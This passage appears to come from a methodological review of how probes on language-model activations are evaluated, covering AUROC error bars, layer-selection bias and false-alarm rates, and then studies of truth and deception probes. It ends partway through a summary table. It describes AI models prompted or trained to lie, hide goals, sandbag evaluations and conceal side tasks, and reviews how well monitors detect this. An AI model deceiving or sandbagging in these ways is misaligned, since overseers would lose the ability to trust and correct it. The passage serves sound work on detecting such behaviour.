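With 50 deceptive and 50 honest replies, the 95 per cent range is 0.39 to 0.61. The smaller class limits the precision, so a test set with 10 deceptive replies and 1,000 honest ones has a wider range, 0.32 to 0.68, and adding more honest replies would hardly narrow it.

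For a probe with a true AUROC of A, the standard approximation by Hanley and McNeil is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (m₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m₊m₋),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

### Why error bars from cross-validation are too narrow

Many papers calculate an error bar from the spread of scores across cross-validation folds, as if each fold were an independent experiment. But in five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their examples. Repeated random splits also reuse test examples. Fifty splits that each hold out 20 per cent of 100 examples produce 1,000 predictions from the same 100 examples. Dividing the spread by the square root of the number of splits makes the error bar shrink as splits are added, even though there are no new data.

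Brain imaging researchers met this problem earlier, when they began training classifiers to decode what people were seeing from scans. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured it by simulating two Gaussian classes that a linear classifier could separate with 75 per cent accuracy. In each of 1,000 simulations, he compared the cross-validated accuracy with the same classifier's accuracy on 10,000 new examples. The table gives the range predicted to contain 90 per cent of the differences, based on the spread across folds, and the range that actually contained 90 per cent.

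| Examples | 50 random splits, calculated | 50 random splits, actual | Leave-one-out, calculated | Leave-one-out, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±3.4 points | ±15.3 points | ±13.8 points | ±18.9 points |
| 100 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 |
| 300 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 |
| 1,000 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 |

Random splits gave slightly more accurate estimates than leaving out one example at a time, but the error bars calculated from them were about four times too narrow. The errors were almost as large for an ideal classifier that needed no training, so most of the error came from having few test examples. *Validating the Validation* (2019), which re-examined a comparison of methods for predicting the effects of drug-like molecules, repeated the simulation for AUROC and also found the error bars too narrow.

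*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) has the same problem. It trained probes to predict whether a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model would solve a programming task, using activations from before the model wrote any code. The AUROC was 0.881, with a reported 95 per cent interval of ±0.008 from 50 overlapping splits. For the dataset's 178 solved and 266 unsolved tasks, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives about ±0.035. The main conclusion still holds with this wider interval, because prompt length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.657. But the interval is too wide to establish differences between the eight layers tested, whose averages lay within 0.005 of each other.

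### How choosing the best layer raises the score

Suppose none of a model's 40 layers contains the property, and a researcher tests a probe at each layer on 100 examples. Each score has a mean of 50 per cent and a standard error of 5 points. The largest of 40 independent normal draws is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer should score about 50 + 2.16 × 5 = 61 per cent. The table shows how this best score depends on the number of probes and test examples. The last row uses 480 probes, the same number as in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*.

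| Independent probes without signal | Best score, 100 test examples | Best score, 1,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 52% |
| 40 | 61% | 53% |
| 480 | 65% | 55% |

In real models, the scores of different layers are correlated. Probes on neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, because they usually share test examples and each layer only adds to the activation it received. If the scores of any two layers have a correlation of ρ, the best layer's expected excess over 50 per cent is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.8, the best of 40 layers would average about 55 per cent instead of 61. The correlation is rarely known, but a permutation test accounts for it if the best layer is chosen again after every shuffle. Selection also matters less if one layer is clearly better than the rest, because noise then seldom changes which layer scores highest.

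Measurements of this effect range from negligible to large. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, using 800 examples per task and 12 layers per model. Depending on the task, reporting the best layer gave an accuracy only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than using the other folds to choose the layer for each test fold.

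The effect was larger in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026), which probed networks trained on recordings of electrical brain activity. Choosing the layer by its test score instead of its validation score raised the result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 cases, it also changed whether the best layer scored higher than the network's output layer. The effect was probably larger partly because some test sets come from very few people. The test set for Alzheimer's disease, for example, has 159 five-second windows from four people.

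The highest test score overstates what the researcher could have achieved, but inflation explains only part of the gap between it and the test score of the layer chosen on validation data. The chosen layer may also really be worse on the test data, especially if the validation and test sets contain different people.

The data used to choose the layer can also change a conclusion about transfer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* compared three rules for choosing a layer on the same held-out medical facts. With the layer chosen on textbook prose alone, AUROC fell by an average of 0.160 when the writing style changed. When the choice could also use the other styles, the average drop was 0.095 with a separate layer for each style and 0.080 with one layer for all styles. Someone who has no examples of the new style should expect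 the larger drop.

### Penalties, token positions and random seeds

Each additional setting that a researcher chooses by its score multiplies the number of candidate probes. With 32 layers, five ridge penalties and two token positions, there are 320 probes to choose from, and ten random seeds would make 3,200. Many of these probes are nearly identical, so the effective number is much smaller, but it is hard to know how much smaller.

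Varoquaux showed the effect of such choices by reversing the labels in every other session of a brain scanning experiment, so that no method should have been able to predict them. He tried almost 50 common combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing. Their scores ranged from 44 to 52 per cent with all 12 sessions, but the best reached 71 per cent with only four.

The number of statistical tests has the same effect as the number of probes. In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which tested many brain locations without correcting for the number of tests, found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with a version of BERT that has random weights. It correlates each principal component at each layer with the sentiment of 300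 film reviews and finds many correlations that are significant at p < 0.05. With 600 such tests, for example, about 30 would be significant by chance.

A correction for the number of tests would remove those correlations. A probe on the random model also predicted sentiment with some success, but that result may be real, because random layers still carry information about the words.

Random seeds matter mostly for nonlinear probes. A ridge-penalised logistic regression has one best solution, so its starting point makes no difference if the optimiser converges. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes for cyberattack requests with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical seed, this lowered the weighted error on the test data by 0.008 on average, with a median of 0.003. Changing the probe's design helped far more, lowering the error from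 0.064 for a linear probe to 0.025 for the best design. The seed with the lowest test error was often much better than the one they chose, so reporting its result would have been misleading.

### Nested cross-validation

A researcher with plenty of data can choose all settings on a validation set and use the test set once. When data are scarce, nested cross-validation lets every example serve for both purposes, but never for both at the same time. With 200 independent examples and the 320 combinations above, it works as follows:

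1. Divide the examples into five outer folds of 40 and set one aside for testing.
2. Divide the other 160 into five inner folds. Train each of the 320 probes on four of them and score it on the fifth, rotating until each inner fold has served once for scoring.
3. Choose the combination with the best average inner score and refit it on all 160 examples, including the standardisation.
4. Score this probe once on the 40 examples set aside in step 1.
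5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for the other four outer folds and average the five scores.

This nested cross-validation takes 5 × (5 × 320 + 1) = 8,005 fits, which is practical for linear probes on stored activations. Both members of a contrast pair must be in the same fold, in the inner and the outer splits alike.

The average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of settings, rather than how well any particular layer works. Di Cicco's study used 50 random outer splits and chose among eight layers and five penalties by five-fold cross-validation within each training set, so its AUROC of 0.881 is free of selection bias. Layer 30 was chosen in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in eight, and every other layer in at least two, so the result does not show that layer 30 is where the model represents whether its code will work. To get a single probe for later use, one would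 run the inner procedure once more on all the data.

Nested cross-validation is unnecessary if the final test uses separate datasets. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose among 32 layers by cross-validation on its training data, keeping each pair in the same fold, and then tested the probes on other datasets. Fixing settings in advance also avoids the problem, though the chosen settings may be poor. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, fixed theirs in advance for their main results because they trained some probes on as few as one positive example, which left none for validation.

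### Estimating a false-alarm rate

A probe that monitors a deployed model usually needs a threshold that keeps false alarms rare. Suppose a test set has 100 negatives, such as honest replies, and the researcher wants a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The threshold then goes at the score of the highest-scoring negative, so it depends on a single example and could be quite different with another sample of 100. The 95 per cent range for its true false-alarm rate runs from about 0.03 to 3.6 per cent.

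A probe that raises no false alarms on 100 independent negatives could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent for r = 0.03. When a test produces no false alarms, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by the number of negatives.

To estimate a 1 per cent rate to within half a percentage point, the number of independent negatives must be about

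0.01 × 0.99 × (1.96/0.005)² ≈ 1,500.

Even then, the estimate is based on only about 15 false alarms. The threshold should come from separate data, because a threshold chosen on the test negatives automatically has the desired false-alarm rate on them.

Few probing studies have enough negatives to estimate a low false-alarm rate precisely. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to recognise conversations where a mistake could cause serious harm. Its six test sets had between 43 and about 1,490 negatives. With 43 negatives, a single false alarm is a rate of 2.3 per cent, so a threshold that keeps the rate to 1 per cent must allow none. Only the largest test set is big enough to estimate a 1 per cent rate to within half a percentage point.

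### Why a high AUROC can hide poor detection

The same study also shows that a probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most positive cases when few false alarms are allowed. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent the best probe caught only 43 per cent of the high-stakes conversations. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that such a probe should not be used alone where false alarms directly affect users, but could pass suspicious cases to a monitor that needs more compute.

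AUROC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. False-alarm rates below 1 per cent cover a hundredth of the curve's width, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the area. In an extreme case where 2 per cent of the negatives score above every positive and the rest score below every positive, the AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate detects none of the positives.

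The gap is large even with well-behaved scores. If the scores of both classes are Gaussian with equal variance, the detection rate at 1 per cent false alarms is

Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.33),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. An AUROC of 0.91 gives a detection rate of 33 per cent, 0.95 gives 50 per cent and 0.99 gives 83 per cent.

The usefulness of a detection rate depends on how rare the positives are. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, a probe that caught 43 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would flag about 10,400 of every million conversations. Only 430 of these, or 4 per cent, would be high-stakes.

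A probe with a higher AUROC than another can detect fewer positives at a strict threshold. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared probes trained on a few spam emails and many ordinary ones with probes trained on equal numbers of both. On text-message spam, which the probes had not seen in training, the additional ordinary emails raised average AUROC by 0.012 but lowered detection at 1 per cent false alarms by 0.031.

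Some safety studies do not test probes under strict limits on false alarms. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which studies how well probes detect different kinds of lies, leaves this to future work and reports AUROC and the share of lies caught at a probability threshold of 0.5. That is reasonable for comparing representations, but a probe that flags everything catches every lie, so the share caught means little without the false-alarm rate.

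### How much data a comparison of two probes needs

Two probes tested on the same examples should have a paired comparison, because many examples are easy or hard for both. McNemar's test uses only the examples that exactly one probe classifies correctly. If probe A alone is right on a examples and probe B alone on b, the statistic is

χ² = (a − b)²/(a + b),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. With 1,000 test examples, a = 60 and b = 40, A is 2 points more accurate and χ² = 4.0, which is just significant. With a = 160 and b = 140 the difference is the same, but χ² is only 1.3.

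Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed a way to choose the size of a dataset for such comparisons. The researcher first runs both probes on a small pilot dataset and measures the gap g between their accuracies. A theoretical bound then gives the number of training examples at which each probe's accuracy should be within g/2 of the best possible:

n = 8 ln(2F/δ)/g².

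Here F is the number of probes that the computer can represent, and δ = 10⁻⁸ is the allowed chance of failure. For 768 dimensions, Zhu and colleagues' version gives about 384/g² training examples, or 153,000 for a gap g of 5 points. They add validation and test sets, each a quarter of that size.

To check these sizes, they repeatedly drew test examples, applied McNemar's test, and measured its power, the share of draws in which it found a significant difference. They aimed for a power of at least 0.8. They compared BERT with older ways of turning text into vectors, such as GloVe, and with a copy of BERT they had damaged by training it on scrambled text.

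| Comparison | Gap in pilots | Recommended training examples | Enough in simulations (training / test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and damaged BERT, swapped words | 9–15 points | 17,000–50,000 | 1,024 / 256 |
| BERT and GloVe, verb tense | 1–5 points | 158,000–4.6 million | 16,384 / 4,096 |
| Linear and neural network probe, sentence length | 2–5 points | 40,000–148,000 | 12,288 / 3,072 |
| Linear and neural network probe, swapped words | 1–2 points | 0.8–7.8 million | not reached at 65,536 / 16,384 |

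The recommended sizes were sufficient wherever the simulations found a difference, but they were often more than ten times larger than necessary. They also vary greatly with the pilot, because the formula divides by the square of a gap that is hard to estimate from a small pilot. In the last comparison, Zhu and colleagues concluded that the two probes could not be distinguished and that the recommendation was meaningless.

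The bound does not really support the recommended sizes either. A probe with 769 parameters, each with 2³² possible values, can take 2^(32 × 769) forms, but Zhu and colleagues count only 2³² × 769. The correct count would make every recommendation for 768 dimensions about 356 times larger, so 22,000 examples would become almost 8 million. The recommendations are therefore best read as a cautious rule of thumb, supported by simulations on older models. No newer recommendation seems to have replaced them, and Acharya and colleagues still cited the paper in November 2026.

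A standard power calculation gives the required test set size more directly. If exactly one of the two probes is right on a share q of the examples, detecting an accuracy difference of g with a power of 0.8 at the 5 per cent level requires about 7.85q/g² test examples. A 2-point difference takes about 2,000 examples to detect if the probes disagree on 10 per cent of them, and about 5,900 if they disagree on 30 per cent.

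## How well the evidence for truth and deception probes holds up

Probes can separate true statements from false ones, and prompted lies from honest replies, in many models and datasets. Their accuracy often falls when the lies come about in a different way from those in the training data. Five questions help in judging each result:

1. Did the researchers keep related examples, such as the two texts of a contrast pair, on the same side of the split?
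2. Do they report the number of training examples n, the number of dimensions d and the regularisation penalty?
3. How large is the sampling error of the test score?
4. Did they run a null test that could expose the most likely wrong explanation?
5. Did the probe work on data built differently from its training data?

### Searching for truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looks for truth without using labels. It turns each question into a contrast pair, with "Yes" as the answer in one text and "No" in the other. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

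(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Before training, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that this removes the most conspicuous difference within the pairs, the answer word itself, but that the next most conspicuous difference may not be knowledge.

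A probe trained without labels can still overfit. With 500 questions, there are 1,000 texts but 4,096 dimensions, so a probe can bring the loss close to zero for practically any assignment of true and false to the questions. A low loss is therefore not evidence that the probe has found truth.

In a 2023 analysis of contrast-consistent search, Fabien Roger reported that random directions averaged about 75 per cent accuracy on the easiest datasets, where guessing would average 50 per cent. Contrast-consistent search did better, but it beat random directions by much less than it beat guessing. Random directions probably do well because comparing two answers to the same question removes most other variation, so on an easy dataset much of what remains is related to the right answer.

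### Transfer between kinds of true and false statement

Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on very simple labelled statements, such as which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means or which of two numbers is larger. These probes might detect likely text instead of true text. Negated statements such as "The city of Beijing is not in China" test this well because the true ones tend to be less likely. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the correlation between truth and likelihood was −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. A probe for likelihood would rank these statements backwards, yet truth probes trained on other statements often did well on them. Probes also transferred better in larger models.

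Those figures come from a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, an online post that tested transfer more widely. The post trained probes on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with 5,120 dimensions, using 400 questions per probe. It combined eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers to produce 1,440 probes, and tested each on every dataset. From layer 13 onwards, 36 per cent of the probes recovered more than 80 per cent of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the target dataset. The probe that generalised best, a difference-of-means probe trained to recognise the topic of encyclopedia entries, recovered 92.8 per cent on average.

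Recovered accuracy is a lenient measure, as a reader pointed out under the post. If the best probe trained on a dataset is 99 per cent accurate, a probe that recovers 80 per cent of that accuracy is right 79 per cent of the time. But if the best probe reaches only 65 per cent, the same recovery gives 52 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing. The post does not list the best probes' accuracies, so its 36 per cent figure is hard to interpret.

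Difference-of-means and logistic regression probes transferred about equally well, although Marks and Tegmark had found the difference-of-means direction much better for steering their 13-billion-parameter model. The exception among the eight methods was the difference of means corrected by the inverse covariance matrix. It did better than the plain version on familiar data but worse on new data, as Marks and Tegmark had also found. The correction depends on the unrelated features in the training data, which differ in other datasets, and the post's 400 questions were far too few for it.

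### A deception probe trained on one pair of instructions

A false statement is not always a lie, so researchers next tried to detect whether a model was being deceptive. In the best-known attempt, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) told the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They then inserted the same factual statement as its reply under both instructions. The probe was a logistic regression on the 8,192 dimensions of layer 22 out of 80. The training data left out the last five tokens of each statement, so it included "The blue whale is the" but not the ending that would make the sentence true or false. They trained a second probe on replies from simple role-playing scenarios.

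The tests included scenarios in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat replies, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive replies. Leakage between paired statements cannot explain this, because the test scenarios came from different datasets than the training statements. Sampling error is not a serious problem either. On the insider trading set, which has 80 honest and 91 deceptive replies, an AUROC of 0.96 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±0.03. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still concluded that performance was not yet good enough for a robust defence.

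The detection rate was partly due to a calibration error. In *Did you lie?*, one of the largest tests of lie detectors, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce it only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of these averages. The code instead used the 99th percentile of the pooled scores of single tokens. After correction, detection on the role-playing data fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. The old threshold must therefore have been too low and flagged more than 1 per cent of the ordinary replies.

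For example, suppose we pool the token scores from 98 replies of 100 tokens each, all with low scores, and two replies of ten tokens each, all with high scores. The high scores make up only 0.2 per cent of the tokens, so the 99th percentile is a low score. A threshold set there flags both short replies, or 2 per cent of the replies. The correction does not affect the AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999.

The low rate of false alarms applies only to chat unrelated to deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a probe trained with the same instructions flagged many harmless passages of fiction. In one of their examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. It answers a question about known software faults truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. The probe seems to respond partly to situations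 in which deception is a theme or would be expected, and a monitor most needs to avoid false alarms on honest replies in those situations.

### Why the wording of the instruction matters so much

Natarajan and colleagues tested the original instructions on ten deception datasets with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which has 3,584 dimensions. The AUROC averaged only 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. The lowest score was on questions from MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to lie. With about 84 honest and 125 deceptive replies, the standard error is 0.04, so 0.374 is about three standard errors below chance, which means the probe tended to rank honest replies above deceptive ones. On sandbagging it scored 0.518, far below the results on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The two studies used different models and replies, so both may be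 right.

They then trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7 per cent, the set of facts 2.5 per cent and the choice of tokens 0.6 per cent. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the instruction pair explained 71.0 per cent.

Such percentages depend on the range of options compared. There were dozens of instruction pairs, but only three layers in the Gemma experiment. Seven of the pairs described non-deceptive behaviour, such as joking, and if the analysis included them, they would have increased the share for instructions. Every set of facts had about 200 statements, so the analysis could not measure the effect of n. The sweep also varied the penalty, but the paper reports only that λ = 1 worked best. It doesn't specify whether the loss is an average or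 a sum, which changes the strength of this penalty by a factor of about 400.

The large share for instructions is still what one would expect from how these probes are trained. Suppose that the difference between the two activations for a fact has three parts: δ, which is common to all deception; a part specific to the wording of the instruction pair, with variance A; and a part specific to the fact, with variance B. Averaging over m facts and K instruction pairs estimates δ with an error variance of

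A/K + B/m.

An ordinary instruction-pair probe uses m = 200 facts but only K = 1 instruction pair. Adding facts reduces the B/m term of the error variance, but the A/K term stays at A. If A and B are equal, going from one instruction pair to 50 reduces the error variance from 1.005A to 0.025A, while going from 200 facts to 10,000 leaves it almost unchanged. For any claim about deception in general, the independent units are therefore the instruction pairs, and this probe has only one.

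Natarajan and colleagues give a different explanation, that the probes detect the intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. Their data cannot establish this, because the reply is identical under both instructions and the label depends only on which instruction the prompt contained. A probe that detected traces of the words "deceptive person" would show the same dependence on wording.

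They also wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Choosing the best of these 16 probes for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. Part of the gain comes from choosing the probes on the test data. If 16 equally good, independent probes each had a standard error of 0.04, the best would appear 0.07 better than the average. The rest of the gain seems to be real, because the best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent by chance. A single probe chosen on validation data for all ten datasets averaged 0.721, only slightly better than the probe using the original instructions.

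Some test sets also have unreliable labels, which limits how well any probe can score. One of the ten comes from a setting in which a model may give a wrong answer to avoid causing harm. Cooney and colleagues used another language model to relabel such data from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and its labels differed for 13 per cent of the responses labelled honest and 34 per cent of those labelled lies. If the new labels were all correct, even a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77 against the original ones.

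### New styles and more than one direction

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when only the style of the text changed. Larger models appeared to do worse under these changes. Adding varied styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983, at both 4 and 27 billion parameters. The apparent disadvantage of larger models therefore came from the narrow training data and is not evidence that they represent deception less clearly.

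The paper also rejects the idea that deception lies along one direction, because one dimension gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more recovered the signal. But an ordinary linear probe also uses only one direction, and such probes scored at least 0.998 on the clean data. The low scores must therefore depend on how the paper chose its single dimension, and they don't show that no single direction works within a dataset. The probes' failure to transfer between domains is stronger evidence against a general deception direction. The paper attributes that failure to the directions themselves, not to a poor choice of layer.

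Permutation tests found no significant subspace for deception in any domain, although combinations of five or more dimensions worked. The paper concludes that the signal is spread over many features, each too weak to pass the test by itself. That fits the data, but a non-significant result can also mean that the test had too little power. The paper did rule out the simpler explanation that the probe only detects how uncertain the model is about its next word. Removing the part of the signal that this uncertainty could predict changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

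Even a more flexible detector can have trouble with kinds of lie it wasn't trained on. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes collecting lies from open-weight models in 12 settings and then fine-tuning the same models to answer whether they had lied. Fine-tuning has far more capacity than any probe because it changes the model itself. It raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but the AUROC was only about 0.70 to 0.75 when the researchers trained on half of the kinds and tested on the others.

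### Lies that come from training

In most of these tests, the prompt gives the model a reason to lie. A more worrying case is a model that has acquired a goal in training and hides it. Researchers study this with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. Cooney and colleagues point out that such a model may not be lying. If training has only taught it to produce a false sentence, it may have no contrary belief for a probe to find. They looked at seven families of existing open-weight model organisms and found little evidence of contrary beliefs in most of them.

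They therefore trained 13 organisms of seven types on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One type believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English. The beliefs appear in the models' written reasoning and affect their behaviour on new tasks. For example, when users ask a gender organism to translate a sentence about themselves into French, it uses the feminine forms. On such tasks, the gender organisms used the trained belief in 60 per cent of cases for one base model and 78 per cent for the other.

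Cooney and colleagues built a test of prompted lying with about 5,000 examples, based on 64 instructions to be honest and 64 to lie. They chose the layer, type of probe and penalty using separate questions and instructions. They tested the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and a new one. For the new probe, they asked the model whether it had lied in its last message and read the activation at its yes-or-no answer. The training data for this probe included both confessions and answers that kept up the lie.

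| Detector | Prompted lies, balanced accuracy | Trained lies, balanced accuracy | Prompted lies, AUROC | Trained lies, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The figures are medians for the two Qwen models and the organisms trained on them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. At 0.52, the share of lies a detector flags is only 4 percentage points higher than the share of honest replies it flags. The instruction-pair probe's AUROC of 0.75 shows that it could still rank lies above honest replies to some extent, so part of the drop came from a threshold that no longer fitted. Setting a better threshold would require examples of the new kind of lie.

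Cooney and colleagues also tested whether the training or the behaviour itself made these lies hard to detect. They prompted an ordinary Qwen model to hide the same belief about the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this model, so the training probably made such lies harder for it to detect. The instruction-pair probe scored 0.50, no better than chance, so it could not detect this kind of lie even without the training.

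All four detectors in the study, the fourth being a language model that read the written reasoning, detected prompted lies better in more capable models. The rank correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. The evidence on trained lies is much narrower, since all the model organisms came from two closely related models and four of the seven types came from one family of behaviours. The paper does not report how many examples its activation probes had or which penalties the search selected.

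### A training set of 163,000 transcripts

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested whether far more training data would improve probes. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Most start from an existing conversation with an honest or deceptive reply, then add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and an honest or deceptive answer. The label depends on the final answer, and all four combinations occur, so the honesty of the first reply does not reveal the label. They also balanced the classes and controlled for length. They estimate that 0.74 per cent of the labels are wrong.

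The training set had up to 152,980 transcripts and the validation set had 5,000, and no source prompt had transcripts in both sets. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 has 4,096 dimensions, so the largest training set gives about 37 examples per dimension. Earlier deception probes often had more dimensions than examples. The simplest probe averages six logistic regressions on different layers and has about 25,000 weights. The largest, called the axial probe, is a small transformer that reads six layers at every token of the final exchange and has 7.3 million weights.

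The probes transferred well to a very different task, detecting when an AI agent had started a hidden side task. The best AUROC for the largest Qwen model was 0.987, over 14 scenarios. The 95 per cent intervals come from resampling runs of these scenarios, so they don't show how much the result might vary with new ones. For most of the larger models, the four types of probe were within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probe scored 0.89 and the axial probe 0.98. Performance generally rose with model size, and width cannot explain this, because the 122-billion-parameter Qwen is narrower than the 9-billion one.

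Another test used false answers that models developed in China gave about politically sensitive subjects. Every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. The test left out answers that a language model classified as neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive, so detecting deception in real use would be harder.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on seven organisms from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. The AUROC was 0.904 to 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a belief about gender, and 0.63 for the one that does badly at mathematics. The axial probe's median AUROC was 0.908, compared with 0.75 in the earlier study.

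This improvement may have little to do with the training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the organism whether it had responded truthfully, inserted "Yes" and "No" in turn as its answer, and used the difference between the probe's two scores. As a baseline, they compared the probabilities the organism gave to the two answers. This baseline uses no probe or training examples, yet its median AUROC was 0.913. They also kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the organism's written reasoning, and only honest denials in which the monitor found no lie. Much of the gain could therefore come from the question, the comparison of two answers and the selection of clear cases.

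The low score for the mathematics organism shows how hard it is to interpret a miss. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the organism may not believe it has the hidden goal when it denies having it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour, which supports their view. But the test kept only denials whose written reasoning looked like lying, so their explanation requires that this reasoning did not reflect what the organism believed. That is possible, because training had taught it what to write there. But without an independent measure of belief, almost any miss could be explained this way.

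### More data, a stronger penalty or more variety?

More data helped the FIBS probes, but with diminishing returns. Going from 39,000 transcripts to the full set raised the AUROC on the side-task test by 0.026 or less in 11 of 12 combinations of model and probe. In the twelfth, an MLP probe on Kimi K3, it rose by 0.175.

Each probe in this comparison went through its data once in batches of 32, so adding data also raised the number of training steps, from about 1,200 to 4,800. For the linear and MLP probes, the loss was still falling at the end of most runs, and the best learning rate was always the highest one tried. The settings came from a Qwen model and suited the MLP probe on Kimi K3 poorly. Some of the gain, especially the 0.175 gain, may come from the extra steps. Insufficient training may also explain part of the linear probe's disadvantage. Repeating the smaller runs with 4,800 steps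 would separate the effect of more data from that of more training.

A stronger penalty does not explain the gains. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried training with and without weight decay, and all four probes they selected were trained without it. The linear probe had 37 training examples per dimension, so it needed little regularisation. The axial probe has about 48 weights per training example, and stopping at the lowest validation loss may have regularised it somewhat. The penalty could matter more for probes trained on a few hundred statements, but none of these studies reports how it affects accuracy at that sample size.

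The results on the variety of training data seem to conflict. Adding new styles to the training data restored performance on unfamiliar styles. But in FIBS, drawing the same number of transcripts from more families made little difference. With 6,000 transcripts, using several families instead of one raised the AUROC of some probes by 0.016 to 0.049. With 39,000, going from 14 families to 28 changed it by at most 0.005. When Cooney and colleagues trained the instruction-pair probe on more varied pairs from Natarajan and colleagues, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

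These findings are compatible if varied training data helps only when it covers something that differs in the test data. Varying the facts did little for instruction-pair probes because the facts were not what made the test data hard. Varying the style helped when the test used a different style. Most FIBS families consist of a conversation followed by a question about it. The side-task test also ends with such a question, so even a few families may cover what matters there. Mixing several kinds of deception could also make a linear probe worse at detecting each kind if they lie along different directions, which may be why the more varied pairs improved probes on some models and worsened them on others.

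No study has independently varied the number of examples, the regularisation penalty and the variety of the data for the same probe. Until one does, we can't tell how much each contributed to the gains since 2025, or how much came from better models and follow-up questions.

### Which claims survive

The table gives answers to the five questions for the four studies that describe their methods most fully: the online comparison of 18 truth datasets and the papers by Natarajan et al., Cooney et al. and Hollinsworth et al.

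| Question | 18 truth datasets | Instruction pairs | 31 models | FIBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
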